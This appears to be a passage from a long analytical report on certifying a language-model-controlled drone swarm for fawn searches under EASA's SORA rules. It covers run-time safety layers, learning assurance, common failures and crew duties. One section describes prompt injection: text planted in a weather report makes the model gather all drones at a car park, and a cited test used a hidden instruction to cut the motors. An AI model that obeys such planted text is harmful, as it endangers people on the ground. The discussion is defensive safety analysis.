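A follow-up paper, *Cognition Envelopes for Bounded Decision Making in Autonomous UAS Operations* (Alarcón Granadeno, Russell Bernal and colleagues, 2025), compared a language model's search plans with a separate calculation of where the missing person was likely to be, based on walking speeds, terrain and the time since the last sighting. When a new clue lay within the expected search area, the check approved 53% of the plans, referred 43% to a person and rejected 5%. For clues further away, it approved 26%, referred 30% and rejected 44%. Approvals rose when the calculation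 also took the new clue into account. These percentages measure how strict the check was, but not how often it was right, since nobody knew which plans would have found the person.

### Hazards that nobody wrote down

Suppose the model mistakes a dog walker for a fawn and keeps a search drone hovering directly over her. The drone has a permitted role and enough battery, and no other drone is nearby. The layer does nothing, because the company never wrote a rule about hovering over people. In ASTM's terms, the situation is outside the monitor's coverage.

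Supporters of the layer can reply that the company only needs to list the dangerous results, not the countless bad decisions that could lead to them. A small drone can hurt someone on the ground in only a few ways, mainly by falling on them or flying into them. The company could limit hovering to 30 seconds in one place, or keep every drone 30 metres from the footpath. Either rule would work regardless of why the model gave the command.

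This is a good reply where a crude rule is enough. A more precise rule, such as never hovering over a person, requires the layer to recognise people. That would probably take another trained model, which the company would have to verify. Crude rules avoid this problem but leave part of the grass unsearched or make the search slower.

The company can also make mistakes in the rules it does write. Ramos Silva and Burke found and fixed several defects in their own safety software, including a height check that could have hidden a breach of the boundary. These defects show that a layer of ordinary software still needs thorough testing.

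### Sensors that the layer and the model share

The layer also depends on accurate data. If drone 2's satellite receiver reports a position 40 metres from the true one, the model may send it into drone 3's path. A separation filter using the same wrong position won't detect the conflict. Ramos Silva and Burke state that all their safety results assume correct data from the drones.

F3269's input manager is meant to catch such errors. If drone 2's reported position jumps 40 metres in a fifth of a second, the input manager can reject it, because no drone in the swarm can fly that fast. But an error that grows by half a metre per second looks like ordinary movement and reaches 40 metres after 80 seconds. To detect it, the layer needs a second source of information, such as radio measurements of the distances between drones. A cheaper precaution is to give each drone its own height, measured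 by air pressure, so that an error in horizontal position doesn't cause a collision, though the highest drones might then find fewer fawns.

This is a serious problem for the layer, but a weak reason to assure the model instead, because a flawless model would also send drone 2 the wrong way if it received the wrong position. The check on a new relay is more robust because it sends real messages to the other drones and doesn't rely on the relay's report that it is ready.

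### Permitted switches that add up to a bad state

Suppose the model changes the relay every two minutes. Each handover meets all the conditions in the table, so the layer permits it, but the flights to and from the relay point use up battery. Eventually every searcher is below 50%, and none can replace the current relay. Schuck and colleagues describe a similar problem with movements. Each motion on their list can be free of collisions, but the drones may still collide while changing from one to the next.

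The company can deal with this by having the layer check one step ahead. A state is recoverable if the default role would bring every drone home safely from it. The layer permits a switch only if it leads to a recoverable state. By induction, a swarm that starts in a recoverable state will still be in one after any number of permitted switches, so nobody has to predict which switches the model will choose.

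However, the swarm's state changes between switches, as batteries drain and the wind picks up. The layer has to keep recalculating and send the drones home while they still have enough battery, even if the model has given no new order. The proof also depends on how accurately the company estimates the battery needed for a flight home.

### When the layer intervenes too often

A layer that rejects most of the model's orders would keep people safe but make the search pointless. Referring decisions to the crew doesn't always solve this. If the fawn company's crew had to judge 43% of the model's decisions, as in the test with nearby clues, they might find it easier to assign the roles themselves.

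ASTM tells designers to set an acceptable rate of false alarms and to prevent "chattering", in which control switches rapidly back and forth. For example, the separation filter could stop two drones when they are 56 metres apart and not release them until the gap reaches 70 metres. The company could also freeze all roles after three rejections in ten minutes and let the crew take over. ASTM also warns designers not to use run-time assurance to make up for a badly designed complex function, so the company would still want a good model even if its safety case didn't depend on one.

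Frequent bad orders are also a safety problem, because no layer will catch all of them. Here the limit of one role change a minute is useful. If the layer ignores every other role order that minute, at most 60 an hour reach the remaining checks, however bad the model is. Assume the worst case, in which all 60 are dangerous and each one that the layer misses crashes one drone. Eight drones build up eight flight hours in that time, so if the layer misses a fraction p of the dangerous orders, the rate of losing control is

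60 × p ÷ 8 = 7.5 × p per flight hour

SAIL II allows one loss of control per 100 flight hours, so the layer could miss at most one dangerous order in 750. At SAIL III, it could miss at most one in 7,500. Neither figure accounts for motor failures or other causes of loss of control.

To show this with 95% confidence, the company would have to give the layer about 2,250 dangerous orders at SAIL II, or 22,500 at SAIL III, without it missing any. That is practical in simulation and requires no claim about how often the model makes mistakes. But the test orders have to represent the dangerous orders the model would give in practice, including those nobody at the company would have thought of.

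## The case that the model itself must be assured

To test a safety layer properly, the company has to know what kinds of dangerous orders its language model gives, which it can learn only by studying the model. The layer also can't stop a bad order that breaks no written rule, so how often such orders get through depends on the model alone. Both are reasons to assure the model itself, which means gathering evidence that it gives safe orders in the conditions it will operate in.

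People who hold this view argue that SORA has no adequate way to examine a program that learned its behaviour from examples. Their best evidence is safety objective 5, on safe and reliable design.

### What SORA requires of the design

At SAIL II, a novel design needs at most a short written justification. From SAIL III up, objective 5 applies in full. It limits how much the drone, and any external system it relies on, may contribute to losses of control inside the operational volume. It therefore protects the walker on the footpath, which containment does not do. EASA sets three levels for this objective.

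| SAIL | What the design must achieve | Main proof |
|---|---|---|
| III | Minimise hazards when a probable malfunction or failure occurs | A functional hazard assessment, a design appraisal and the designer's statement of compliance |
| IV | Also detect, report and manage any malfunction or failure that would lead to a hazard | Also a safety assessment to a recognised standard, and an EASA design verification report |
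| V and VI | Also keep serious failures below set frequencies, let no single failure cause a catastrophe, and build critical software to a recognised standard | An EASA type certificate |

Suppose the company takes its eight drones to the suburb described earlier to look for lost dogs. With observers and the sheltering credit, the operation is SAIL III, where each drone is allowed to lose control once in 1,000 flight hours. EASA gives an example in which technical causes account for a tenth of those losses, or one in 10,000 flight hours (10⁻⁴ per hour).

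If the model makes one role decision a minute, it makes 60 decisions while the eight drones build up eight flight hours, or 75,000 decisions in 10,000 flight hours. To stay within one loss of control per 10,000 flight hours, at most one decision in 75,000 could make a drone lose control, even if no motor, battery or radio ever failed. GPT 5.2 had three collisions in ten runs of the star formation. That task was harder than choosing a relay, and newer models would do better, but their failure rate would have to be thousands of times lower.

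EASA calls the 10% share for technical failures "traditional". In crewed aviation, people make most of the decisions, and most of the remaining 90% covers their mistakes and the weather. When a program makes some of those decisions instead, its mistakes count as technical failures. The company could reasonably ask for a larger technical share, since its crew has fewer chances to make mistakes. EASA says only that the share "could be" 10⁻⁴, which leaves room to negotiate, but it doesn't explain how to divide the total when software does part of the crew's job.

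#### A hazard assessment for choosing roles

A functional hazard assessment lists what the system does, how each function could go wrong and how serious the result would be. For the function "assign roles", the company might write down four cases:

- The model gives no answer, and the drones keep their roles.
- The answer comes too late to be useful.
- The answer names a role that doesn't exist, and the software rejects it.
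- The answer is valid but wrong, for example because it sends the relay home while three drones over the houses still need it.

This exercise is useful, and a company can do it for a language model. But the company would have difficulty showing that it has minimised the fourth hazard. For a motor, it could use the manufacturer's failure data and replace the part before it wears out. A language model doesn't wear out, and its rate of wrong answers depends on the situation and how the prompt describes it. The earlier dispute over whether a bad order counts as a failure also applies here.

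At SAIL IV, the company would need a way to detect such an answer during the flight. The model can't reliably check its own answers, so the company would need a second system with enough information about relays to detect a bad choice, such as the safety layer with its test messages.

Objective 5 covers software development only from SAIL V. At that level, if development errors could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic failure, developers must follow a standard or method that EASA considers adequate. This requirement therefore applies to the city at SAIL V but not to the suburb at SAIL III, and the usual standard doesn't fit a language model.

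### Why ordinary software assurance doesn't fit

The usual standard for software on aircraft is DO-178C, known in Europe as ED-12C. Developers begin with what the software has to do, split that into detailed requirements, and write code for each one. They must then trace every requirement to its code and a test, and every piece of code back to a requirement. For more critical software, they also measure how much of the code the tests exercise, to find code that doesn't correspond to any requirement.

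A new relay must have at least half its battery left, and an inspector could point to the sentence that required this, the line of code that checks it and the test that covers that line.

Developers could trace and test the program that runs a language model in the same way, but that program mostly multiplies and adds numbers, and it would run a good model or a terrible one. The choice of relay comes from the model's billions of parameters, whose individual values can't be traced to any requirement. Measuring how much of the code the tests run doesn't help either, because a single question to the model runs nearly all the code that matters.

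Putting the battery rule in the prompt doesn't solve this, since the model may not follow it.

*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) describes machine learning as inferring functions from data instead of coding them from requirements. EASA's paper for the September 2026 aviation conference says it may be difficult to describe a learned system's behaviour fully by breaking requirements down into smaller ones. A US government report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), reports great potential in uses such as collision avoidance, but also uncertainty about how to certify them confidently.

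### EASA's guidance on artificial intelligence

EASA has been working on a replacement for this missing link. It divides AI in aviation into four levels. At Level 0, AI gathers and analyses information without any connection to a decision. At Level 1 it assists a person, and at Level 2 it takes decisions or actions automatically under human oversight. At Level 3 it may operate with little or no human intervention in real time.

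The fawn company's controller is probably at Level 2 if the crew can follow each role switch and reverse it in time. If they can only watch eight moving dots and press a stop button, Level 3 fits better. EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself, so the company couldn't claim Level 2 just by having someone in the van.

The distinction matters because EASA's documents cover different levels. Issue 02 of its concept paper, from March 2024, gives guidance on Levels 1 and 2. Issue 03, which EASA (2026) proposed on 3 June, adds Level 3 and two more techniques, reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and symbolic AI (reasoning from explicit facts and rules). The consultation closed on 12 August. These papers are guidance, so an operator doesn't have to follow them.

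Binding rules are further off. In November 2025, EASA proposed general specifications for trustworthy AI in NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the comment period closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not published its responses by September. A second proposal is supposed to apply the specifications to each area of aviation. EASA's *Terms of Reference for rulemaking task RMT.0742* list both drone regulations among those it intends to amend, including Regulation 2019/947, which governs the specific category. The rules should therefore eventually apply to operations like the fawn search, but the general proposal doesn't change SORA.

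#### Whether the guidance covers language models

The first proposal is a poor fit for the company's controller. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, it covers Levels 1 and 2 and systems built with supervised or unsupervised learning, and leaves generative AI for later. (In supervised learning, developers train a model on examples with the right answers attached. In unsupervised learning, the model looks for patterns without them.)

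Proposed Issue 03 goes further by including large language models, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned essay on its opening chapters. The essay reports that the draft allows off-the-shelf models under strict limits on how critical their function may be. This would help the company, which will almost certainly use a model that somebody else trained. But relying on a draft would be unwise, and a limit on criticality could still exclude a model whose mistakes can crash drones.

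### How learning assurance works

EASA's term for its replacement is learning assurance. Where ordinary assurance follows the code, learning assurance follows the data, the training and the finished model. In Issue 02, the main steps are roughly these:

1. The developer defines what the model has to do and the conditions in which it has to do it.
2. The developer collects and prepares data that represent those conditions, and keeps separate sets for training and testing.
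3. The developer chooses the type of model and the training method, and records why.
4. The developer trains the model and measures its performance on data it has not seen.
5. The developer installs the model on the computer that will run it, and checks that it still behaves the same way.
6. The developer verifies the data and the training again, and tests the installed model against the original requirements.

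Engineers usually draw software development as a V, with design going down one side and testing up the other. EASA adds a second V for the data and training and calls the result a W.

The declared conditions, called the operational design domain, partly replace the traces from code to requirements. An inspector can't show which requirement produced an answer, but can check that the developer prepared and tested the model for that situation. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, calls this domain a key part of the developer's argument. Werner also notes that there are no regulatory guidelines on the tools and methods for meeting EASA's objectives. A company could therefore agree with every step above and still not know how much testing would satisfy its authority.

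#### The industry standard

SAE International, a US engineering standards organisation, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation electronics, have run a joint committee on the subject since 2019. SAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) set out what a standard for machine learning in aircraft and ground systems would require. That standard will be called ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE.

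The standard is behind schedule. Slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave a target of June 2026 when they were presented in August 2025, but the page for EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the European half of the committee, now lists the document as a draft due on 31 December 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) calls it the first international standard for developing and certifying AI built into aerial vehicles and ground equipment. That scope could include both a model on a drone and one on a laptop in the van.

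The committee plans a separate report on reinforcement learning for June 2027, but its list has nothing specifically on generative models or on systems that keep learning in service. Even after the standard is published, an authority or EASA would still have to accept it for this use under SORA.

#### Two methods from York

Researchers at the University of York have published two methods that companies can already use. One of them, AMLAS (2021), is for a single machine-learning component and has six stages: defining the component's safety role, setting its safety requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it, and deploying it. At each stage, the developer writes down a claim and the evidence for it, and together these form a safety case for the component.

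SACE, from 2022, covers a whole autonomous system in its surroundings. It starts with where the system will operate and the scenarios in which its decisions could be dangerous, then works through the safety requirements, the design and possible failures. One stage deals with what the system should do outside the conditions its designers planned for. In the fawn search, such a condition might be a low sun that makes warm stones look like animals.

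AMLAS was written mainly for supervised learning in which training ends before the system is used. Its data and training stages assume that the developer controls both, which the fawn company does not. SACE suits the company better because it doesn't depend on one type of model and can include the crew and the safety layer. Neither method is legally required, and EASA's text on objective 5 doesn't mention them, but an operator could still use them to organise its evidence.

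#### Models that change after approval

EASA's Issue 02 covers only models whose settings stay frozen after approval. The fawn company can meet that condition by keeping its own copy of the model. But a frozen model can still behave differently if the software around it saves notes from earlier flights and adds them to the prompt. AeroWeaver's memory of past rewards works in a similar way. An authority should therefore ask the company to freeze the prompt and any stored memory too.

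SORA's objective 7 requires the operator to check periodically that its drones still match the authorised configuration, and an unannounced update to a rented model could break that match without the operator noticing. At SAIL III, objective 13 requires evidence, such as a service agreement, that any external service necessary for safety performs well enough. A provider might guarantee an answer within two seconds, but is unlikely to guarantee that the answer will name the right relay.

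### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, doesn't directly fill the gap. It sets requirements for high-risk AI, including data governance, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, but Article 2(2) exempts products already under EU aviation law from most of its direct requirements. The Act's list of such products specifically includes unmanned aircraft and the equipment for controlling them remotely.

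Article 108 instead changes the main aviation regulation so that the European Commission has to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules about AI that serves as a safety component. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to those requirements. The fawn company therefore can't substitute compliance with the AI Act for aviation evidence, and its authority can't simply apply the Act's high-risk checklist to the drones, so both have to wait for the aviation rules.

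The Act also places separate duties on companies that supply general-purpose models, such as publishing a summary of the training data. Those duties apply whether or not a customer connects the model to a drone, and they could help the fawn company a little with its own evidence.

### Testing the company's controller against the objectives

The authority could ask the company to follow learning assurance anyway. The company runs an unchanged copy of a bought model on its own computer, with a fixed prompt template. Four of the main objectives show how much of the process it could complete.

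#### A defined operating domain

The company could probably meet this requirement. It could declare that the model works with up to eight drones, four roles, three battery bands, wind below 8 metres per second, and a search area of at most 3 square kilometres. Ordinary software can check those conditions before every decision and stop using the model if any of them fails.

The domain must also include the text. The template covers most of it, but the company would still have to either stop the crew from typing requests in their own words or use a separate model to turn each request into a menu choice for the crew to confirm.

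#### Control of the training data

EASA expects controls on how developers collect, select and label data, and on whether the data represent real operations. It also states that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process". The company would fail to meet these expectations for most of the model, because it didn't choose the text the model learned from and probably can't inspect it. A published summary might show that the text came from websites and books, but not whether it contained bad advice about radio relays.

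The company could train the model further on examples it controls, as Wang and colleagues did for RALLY, but the model's billions of parameters would still mostly reflect the original training.

The company could better meet the objective by training a small network from scratch only to choose roles, like the one in RALLY. It could then record every example and who decided the right answer. But if it took the answers from a language model, as Wang and colleagues did at first, the company would still be relying on that model's judgement, even though it controlled the list of examples.

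#### Bounds on generalisation

Generalisation means performing well in situations that were not in the training data. Learning theory offers a mathematical bound on how badly a model can do. One simple version, for a model chosen from H possible models using n independent examples, is

true error rate ≤ error rate in training + √[(ln H + ln(1/δ)) ÷ 2n]

where δ is the chance that the bound is wrong. A model with more settings has a larger H, so it needs more examples for the bound to be useful.

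A model with 8 billion settings, each stored in 16 bits, has 2 to the power of 128 billion possible versions, so ln H is about 89 billion. With RALLY's 8,231 examples, the square root comes to about 2,300. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing about how often the model is wrong. Tighter bounds exist for language models, but they concern how well a model predicts text on average, not whether it picks a safe relay. Even a small network with 10,000 settings would need about 5.5 million examples to bring the square root in the simple bound down to 0.1.

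The company can do much better by ignoring how the model was trained and testing the finished model. If it tests the model in n new situations and sees no dangerous choices, it can be 95% confident that the true rate of dangerous choices is below about 3 ÷ n. To support a rate of one in 75,000, it would need 225,000 situations without a dangerous choice. At two seconds per answer, that would take a computer a little over five days.

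This simulation test is practical, and probably the most useful thing the company could do. But as with tests of the safety layer, the simulated situations have to resemble those in real flights. The company also has to repeat the test whenever it changes the model or the wording of the prompt. Even then, an attacker or unusual conditions could produce situations that are very rare in the simulator.

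#### Explainability

EASA wants explanations to suit the people who need them. According to the essay on Proposed Issue 03, the draft separates the explanations a user needs during operation from those engineers and accident investigators need afterwards.

The company could satisfy the crew without access to the model's reasoning. Ordinary software can display "drone 2 replaces drone 7 as relay; drone 7 has 22% battery left; switch in 40 seconds" and a button to stop the switch.

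The investigators would be harder to satisfy. Replaying the decision would show them what the model did. If asked why, the model can write a sensible explanation about batteries and radio coverage, but that explanation is also predicted text and may not describe the calculation that led to the choice. The company could change one input value at a time to see which change alters the answer. That would give investigators some evidence about one decision, but not a rule they could read and apply to the next.

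### Inputs that someone has manipulated

The tests above don't cover deliberate attempts to fool the model. SORA doesn't either, because it excludes security from its scope. EASA notes that authorities may consider cybersecurity as an additional category of harm under Article 12 of Regulation 2019/947. If the authority doesn't add it, the company can complete all ten SORA steps without considering a deliberate attack on the model.

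This exclusion matters more for a language model than for ordinary swarm software. To take control of ordinary software, an attacker usually has to steal a password or find a programming flaw. A language model reads instructions and information as one stream of text, so an attacker may be able to take control just by hiding a false instruction in the information. In Ramos Silva and Burke's test, the hidden instruction to cut the motors worked this way.

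Suppose the fawn company's software adds the local weather report to the prompt, and someone who can edit that report inserts a sentence telling the model to gather all the drones at the car park. The model follows that instruction, even though the drones, radio links and autopilots all work perfectly.

An average error rate doesn't protect against this. If one prompt in a million makes the model behave dangerously, random testing will probably miss it and ordinary flights will seldom encounter it. But an attacker can look for that prompt and send it every day. The authority could then conclude very little from the company's 225,000 successful tests.

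A strict template reduces the danger, since software can accept a wind speed as a number and discard everything else in the report. It doesn't stop someone from sending false numbers, such as a false position. The joint SAE and EUROCAE committee plans a separate report on information security for AI, also due at the end of December 2026. Until more specific guidance exists, an authority could reasonably ask for a list of every source of text in the prompt and who can change it. Even a small company could produce this list with little work.

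### Whether this is too much for a field search

One reply is that a company shouldn't need a full learning assurance programme to look for fawns. At SAIL II, SORA allows one loss of control in 100 flight hours because a falling drone is unlikely to hit anyone. It also allows ordinary parts and software, regardless of how they were developed. Requiring the company to account for all the text its model was trained on would cost far more than the drones and might end the project, leaving farmers to search on foot or not at all.

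EASA's statements support this reply. Its conference paper calls for assurance in proportion to the safety risk and to how much people rely on the AI. It also allows that AI tools used by approved aviation organisations may need no qualification if something else fully and independently verifies their outputs. A verified safety layer is similar, though it doesn't check every aspect of an order. AINonline's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) quotes EASA's wish to encourage "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas". A few fields at dawn seem to be such an area.

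This convincingly answers a demand for full assurance at SAIL I or II, but not a demand for some evidence. If technical causes are again allowed to account for a tenth of all losses of control, the limit at SAIL II is one such loss per 1,000 flight hours, or one dangerous decision in 7,500. Supporting that figure would take 22,500 simulated situations without a dangerous decision, which a computer could run in about half a day. Building a realistic simulator would take longer, but the company needs one anyway to develop the swarm.

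EASA also suggests that authorities ask applicants about the system's intended function, operating limits, human role, data sources, test evidence and monitoring before discussing how to approve it. The fawn company could answer most of these questions in a few pages. It would have to admit that it doesn't know what data its model learned from, but at SAIL II the authority could reasonably accept that.

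The reply is much weaker in the suburb. At SAIL III, thousands of people may live in each square kilometre of the search area, and the model is allowed to contribute to only a very small number of losses of control. Yet the designer can declare compliance without EASA examining the model, and no finished standard specifies what evidence should support the declaration. At SAIL IV, EASA would at least have to verify the design. An authority that receives the suburban application can refuse to rely on the designer's declaration alone, and it should refuse when a language model chooses roles without an effective safety layer.

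## Whether drones that share a model and a crew can be assessed one by one

SORA limits how often each drone may lose control, measured over its own flight hours. At SAIL III, the limit is once in 1,000 hours, whether the drone flies alone or with seven others. But the fawn company's eight drones take commands from one language model, run the same software and depend on the same few people in a van. One mistake could therefore affect all eight at once, which an authority would miss if it assessed a single drone and multiplied the risk by eight.

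### What the eight drones share

EASA lets a single SORA cover several simultaneous flights, so the company can submit one application for the whole swarm. Such flights are called multiple simultaneous operations, which means that several drones are under common, centralised flight management. The drones may operate relative to each other, as in a light show, or independently. The British standards organisation BSI makes the same distinction in its definition of *multiple simultaneous operations* and gives logistics as an example of independent flights.

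The advice to examine common-mode failures is for drones that operate relative to each other. The company's swarm follows a leader, and the drones behind the wood need a relay, so any argument that the searchers are independent because each covers its own strip of grass would be weak. Even independent drones can share a fault, such as a bad software update that reaches every drone overnight, so an authority would do well to ask for the analysis in either case.

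EASA doesn't specify what the analysis should contain. The company could start by listing everything the drones have in common.

| What the drones share | How it could affect several at once | A possible precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | It sends every searcher to the village | A boundary check on each drone |
| Satellite positioning | Interference shifts every reported position | Separate heights, measured by air pressure |
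| Safety layer | Every separation filter has the same bug | A termination system that uses different software |
| Radio link to the van | All eight lose contact and fly home together | Separate return heights and landing times |
| Wind | Every drone needs more battery than planned to get home | Sending some drones home early |
| Crew | Everyone watches one drone in trouble and misses another | One person who always watches the rest |

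Putting a separate copy of the model on each drone, as in RALLY, would not make the drones' mistakes independent. Identical copies given similar reports will tend to give the same answer, even when it is wrong. Different models would give the same answer less often, but the company would have to test each one, and models trained on similar text may still share some mistakes.

### Eight exits, together or apart

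At low and medium containment, the numerical limit is fewer than one exit from the operational volume per 1,000 flight hours. Suppose each drone is right at that limit. The swarm builds up eight flight hours in every hour it flies, so the expected number of exits is

8 × 10⁻³ = 0.008 per hour of swarm flight

This holds whether the drones leave one at a time or all together. The table compares the two extremes, assuming that every drone that leaves crashes. The city has 50,000 people per square kilometre, all of them outdoors, and the farmland has 50.

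| | Each drone fails separately | All eight fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Events per 1,000 hours of swarm flight | 8 | 1 |
| Drones that leave in each event | 1 | 8 |
| Exits per 1,000 hours of swarm flight | 8 | 8 |
| Expected deaths per event, farmland | 0.0003 | 0.0026 |
| Expected deaths per event, city | 0.33 | 2.6 |

SORA's target is an average number of deaths per flight hour, so it treats these two swarms as equally safe. The public probably would not, because one accident that kills three people tends to attract more attention than three accidents, months apart, that kill one person each. An authority may also reasonably want to avoid the single accident more.

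A real swarm would be between the two extremes. Suppose that 10% of each drone's exits have a cause that affects the whole swarm. All eight drones would then leave together about once in 10,000 hours of swarm flight. At 1%, this would happen about once in 100,000 hours. If the drones were independent, the chance that all eight would leave in the same hour would be (10⁻³)⁸, or 10⁻²⁴. Almost all the risk of a mass exit therefore comes from shared causes, even if they account for only a small fraction of exits, and the company can't estimate that fraction by studying one drone.

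The averages also stop being equal once the crew has to respond. At a search speed of 10 metres per second, the crew has about 5.5 seconds to cut a drone's motors after it enters a 100-metre buffer. Suppose the crew needs 1.5 seconds to notice the problem and two seconds to select and stop each drone. If one drone enters the buffer, the crew stops it with two seconds to spare. If all eight enter together, the crew stops two in time, and the other six land beyond the buffer.

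One button that stops all eight drones would save the crew from having to choose which to stop first, but pressing it by mistake would bring down the whole swarm. A cover over the button makes that less likely but slows the crew slightly. Automatic termination on each drone also removes the need to choose.

### Collisions within the swarm

EASA leaves the risk of drones colliding with each other to a future revision of SORA, but crashes caused by these collisions still count towards the company's rate of losing control.

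The risk grows with the size of the swarm. A swarm of n drones contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so eight drones make 28 pairs. Suppose that each pair collides c times per hour on average. Each collision brings down two drones, and the swarm builds up n flight hours per hour, so the rate of losing control is

[n(n − 1)/2 × c × 2] ÷ n = (n − 1) × c per flight hour

This is zero for a drone flying alone and 7c for eight drones. SAIL II allows one loss of control per 100 flight hours, so a given pair could collide at most once in 700 hours, even if collisions were the only cause of loss of control. At SAIL III, the limit is once in 7,000 hours.

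The formula treats every pair of drones as equally likely to meet. In the fawn search, two drones at opposite ends of the fields will hardly ever meet, while a drone on its way to take over as relay may cross several others' paths. The number of dangerous crossings therefore depends partly on how often the model changes roles. The failure rate of a single drone, however accurately measured, does not include this part of the risk.

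### What light shows prove

Authorities already approve swarms much larger than eight. *WHY DO I NEED OPERATIONAL AUTHORISATION?*, by EU Drone Port, a consultancy that prepares applications, lists an approved flight of 400 drones in controlled airspace and urban settings. The firm explains that a drone show needs an operational authorisation in the specific category. Its guide to the process covers the SORA analysis, flight termination systems and measures to protect people on the ground.

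Four hundred drones make 79,800 pairs. By the formula above, each pair could collide at most once in 39,900 hours at SAIL II. Show operators can deal with this because they normally fix the choreography beforehand. A computer can step through the whole show before takeoff and find the smallest distance between any two drones. The organisers can also close off the ground underneath.

The fawn company might be able to close its fields, but it can't check the paths beforehand because it doesn't know where the model will send each drone. The shows are good evidence that the number of drones is no obstacle to approval under SORA, but weak evidence that an authority would approve an unscripted swarm.

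Even show operators want a simpler process. ENAC, the French civil aviation university, lists several improvements, including a drone class for swarms, a predefined risk assessment, and a generic approval with a short mission sheet for each show. In a predefined assessment, the authorities do the analysis once for a standard type of flight. The generic approval would suit a company that moves from farm to farm. EASA already allows authorities to consider an authorisation without fixed locations if the operator has good enough procedures for drawing the volumes and buffers at each site. A predefined assessment would be less useful, because it would have to state what the swarm may do.

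For now, an operator of any other kind of swarm has to make its own case. According to *Regulatory-Compliant Integration of Drone Swarms*, an article in the trade magazine *Drones*, the EU has no specific rules for swarms, and swarms other than light shows have not yet become a real issue.

### Attempts to extend the method

*SORA Methodology for Multi-UAS Airframe Inspections in an Airport* (Martinez, Sanchez-Cuevas and colleagues, 2021) applies SORA 2.0 to two drones that photograph a parked cargo plane at Luxembourg Airport. The researchers chose this case because earlier work had mostly considered single drones. One study they cite, on filming sports events, was intended for several drones but analysed the risk of only one. Another, on disaster response, concluded that SORA 2.0 did not cover the risks of using several drones together.

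They solved this by making the two drones as independent as possible. Each drone had its own operational volume on one side of the plane and a tether limited to 30 metres. Each also had its own pilot, ground station operator and observer. A coordinator supervised both teams and, if one drone got into trouble, would order the other team to stop or land. The drones flew some tasks autonomously, but a person selected each task from a list of four: take off, land, move freely or inspect.

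Martinez and colleagues concluded that the authorities could evaluate the operation positively. This seems reasonable, because their precautions turn one operation with two drones into something close to two operations with one drone each. But they needed seven people for two drones. With the same arrangement, the fawn company would need 25 people for eight drones, which is probably enough people to search the grass on foot instead.

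The company could copy the separate volumes without the large crew. If each drone had its own strip or post, and only one at a time could leave its place to take on a new role, then only the moving drone could meet any of the other seven. The number of pairs that could meet at any moment would fall from 28 to seven. The model could still choose the roles, though it might have to wait for one drone to arrive before moving the next.

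Martinez and colleagues gave every drone its own crew, but JARUS assumes that this will not happen. In March 2024 it published an annex on multiple simultaneous operations, which belongs to its certification specifications for drones and not to SORA. Unmanned Airspace's *New JARUS document CS-UAS Annex B supports multiple simultaneous unmanned operations* reports that the annex covers drones flying relative to each other as well as independently. The annex assumes that people cannot sufficiently manage each drone in such an operation, or keep it safe without automated or autonomous functions.

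According to EU Drone Port's *Management of Multiple Simultaneous UA Flight Operation*, the annex instead calls for automated systems to handle most tasks, including monitoring for conflicts between drones, and for procedures to manage failures. The operators should be able to step in at critical moments and take direct control if necessary.

The annex would help the company design its system, and an authority could draw questions from it. However, EASA does not list it as part of SORA, so following it would not by itself show that the swarm meets SORA's objectives. Its main assumption is also hard to reconcile with SORA's definition of control, which depends on the crew.

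### Whether a crew can manage a switch it did not foresee

The EASA glossary partly resolves this. Its definition of contingency procedures includes those that the drone itself performs in an autonomous flight, so an automatic return after the loss of a relay should count as one, even if nobody in the van did anything.

But the glossary also describes the remote pilot of an automatic flight as someone who monitors the drone's course and can change it at any time. Doing this for eight drones at once is difficult, and harder if the pilot has to work out why drone 2 has just turned round.

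The company would do better to define "manage" by a few conditions that the crew can check without knowing the model's reasons. For example, every drone must be inside the volume, in radio contact and able to get home on its remaining battery, and the command to halt the swarm must work regardless of which drone has which role. A surprising switch would be manageable if all these conditions stayed true, but the crew would have to act if any became false, even if the switch looked sensible.

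#### What SORA requires of the crew

Several operational safety objectives concern the crew and its equipment. The main requirements for the farmland and the suburb are as follows.

| Objective | Farmland, SAIL II | Suburb, SAIL III |
|---|---|---|
| 9: a trained crew | The company declares its training and keeps evidence of it | Also a syllabus and training based on competence |
| 16: coordination between crew members | Procedures for dividing tasks and communicating, which the company declares adequate | Also tested procedures, adequate communication devices and training in teamwork |
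| 18: automatic protection of the drone's flight limits | No proof normally required | No single pilot input may take the drone beyond its limits |
| 19: recovery from human error | No proof normally required | Systems that detect or correct errors must follow good industry practice |
| 20: a suitable interface | The designer checks by inspection or analysis that it is clear and doesn't cause undue fatigue or mistakes | The same |

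Objectives 18 and 19 concern human error, which EASA defines as "human action with unintended consequences", so they don't cover the language model's mistakes. Objective 18 protects against a pilot who pushes a drone past its safe speed. The same protection may well block an excessive speed command from the model, but it wouldn't stop the model from sending the relay home too early, because that doesn't exceed any flight limit.

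Objective 18 also does not apply if the operator shows that the pilot is not in the loop. But claiming this would make it harder for the company to argue that the crew is managing the flight.

Objective 19's examples of human error are a badly loaded payload that might fall off and an antenna mast that somebody forgot to extend. If the model chooses the wrong relay by itself, no person has made an error. If the company adds a button for the pilot to approve each switch, and the pilot approves the wrong relay, any resulting crash involves a human error, and objective 19 becomes relevant to the design of the screen. The button doesn't improve the model's choices, so it improves safety only if the pilot notices bad ones and has time to reject them.

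The model's errors fall under objective 5, which at SAIL II requires a short justification at most. So on the farm, the company has to say much more about its people than about the model, which gives most of the orders.

Training under objective 9 has a similar gap. It has to prepare the crew for abnormal situations and emergencies caused by technical problems, external systems, human errors or the weather. A valid but poorly chosen order from a working model doesn't clearly belong to any of these categories. The company is still free to include unexpected role switches in its training, and would be wise to do so.

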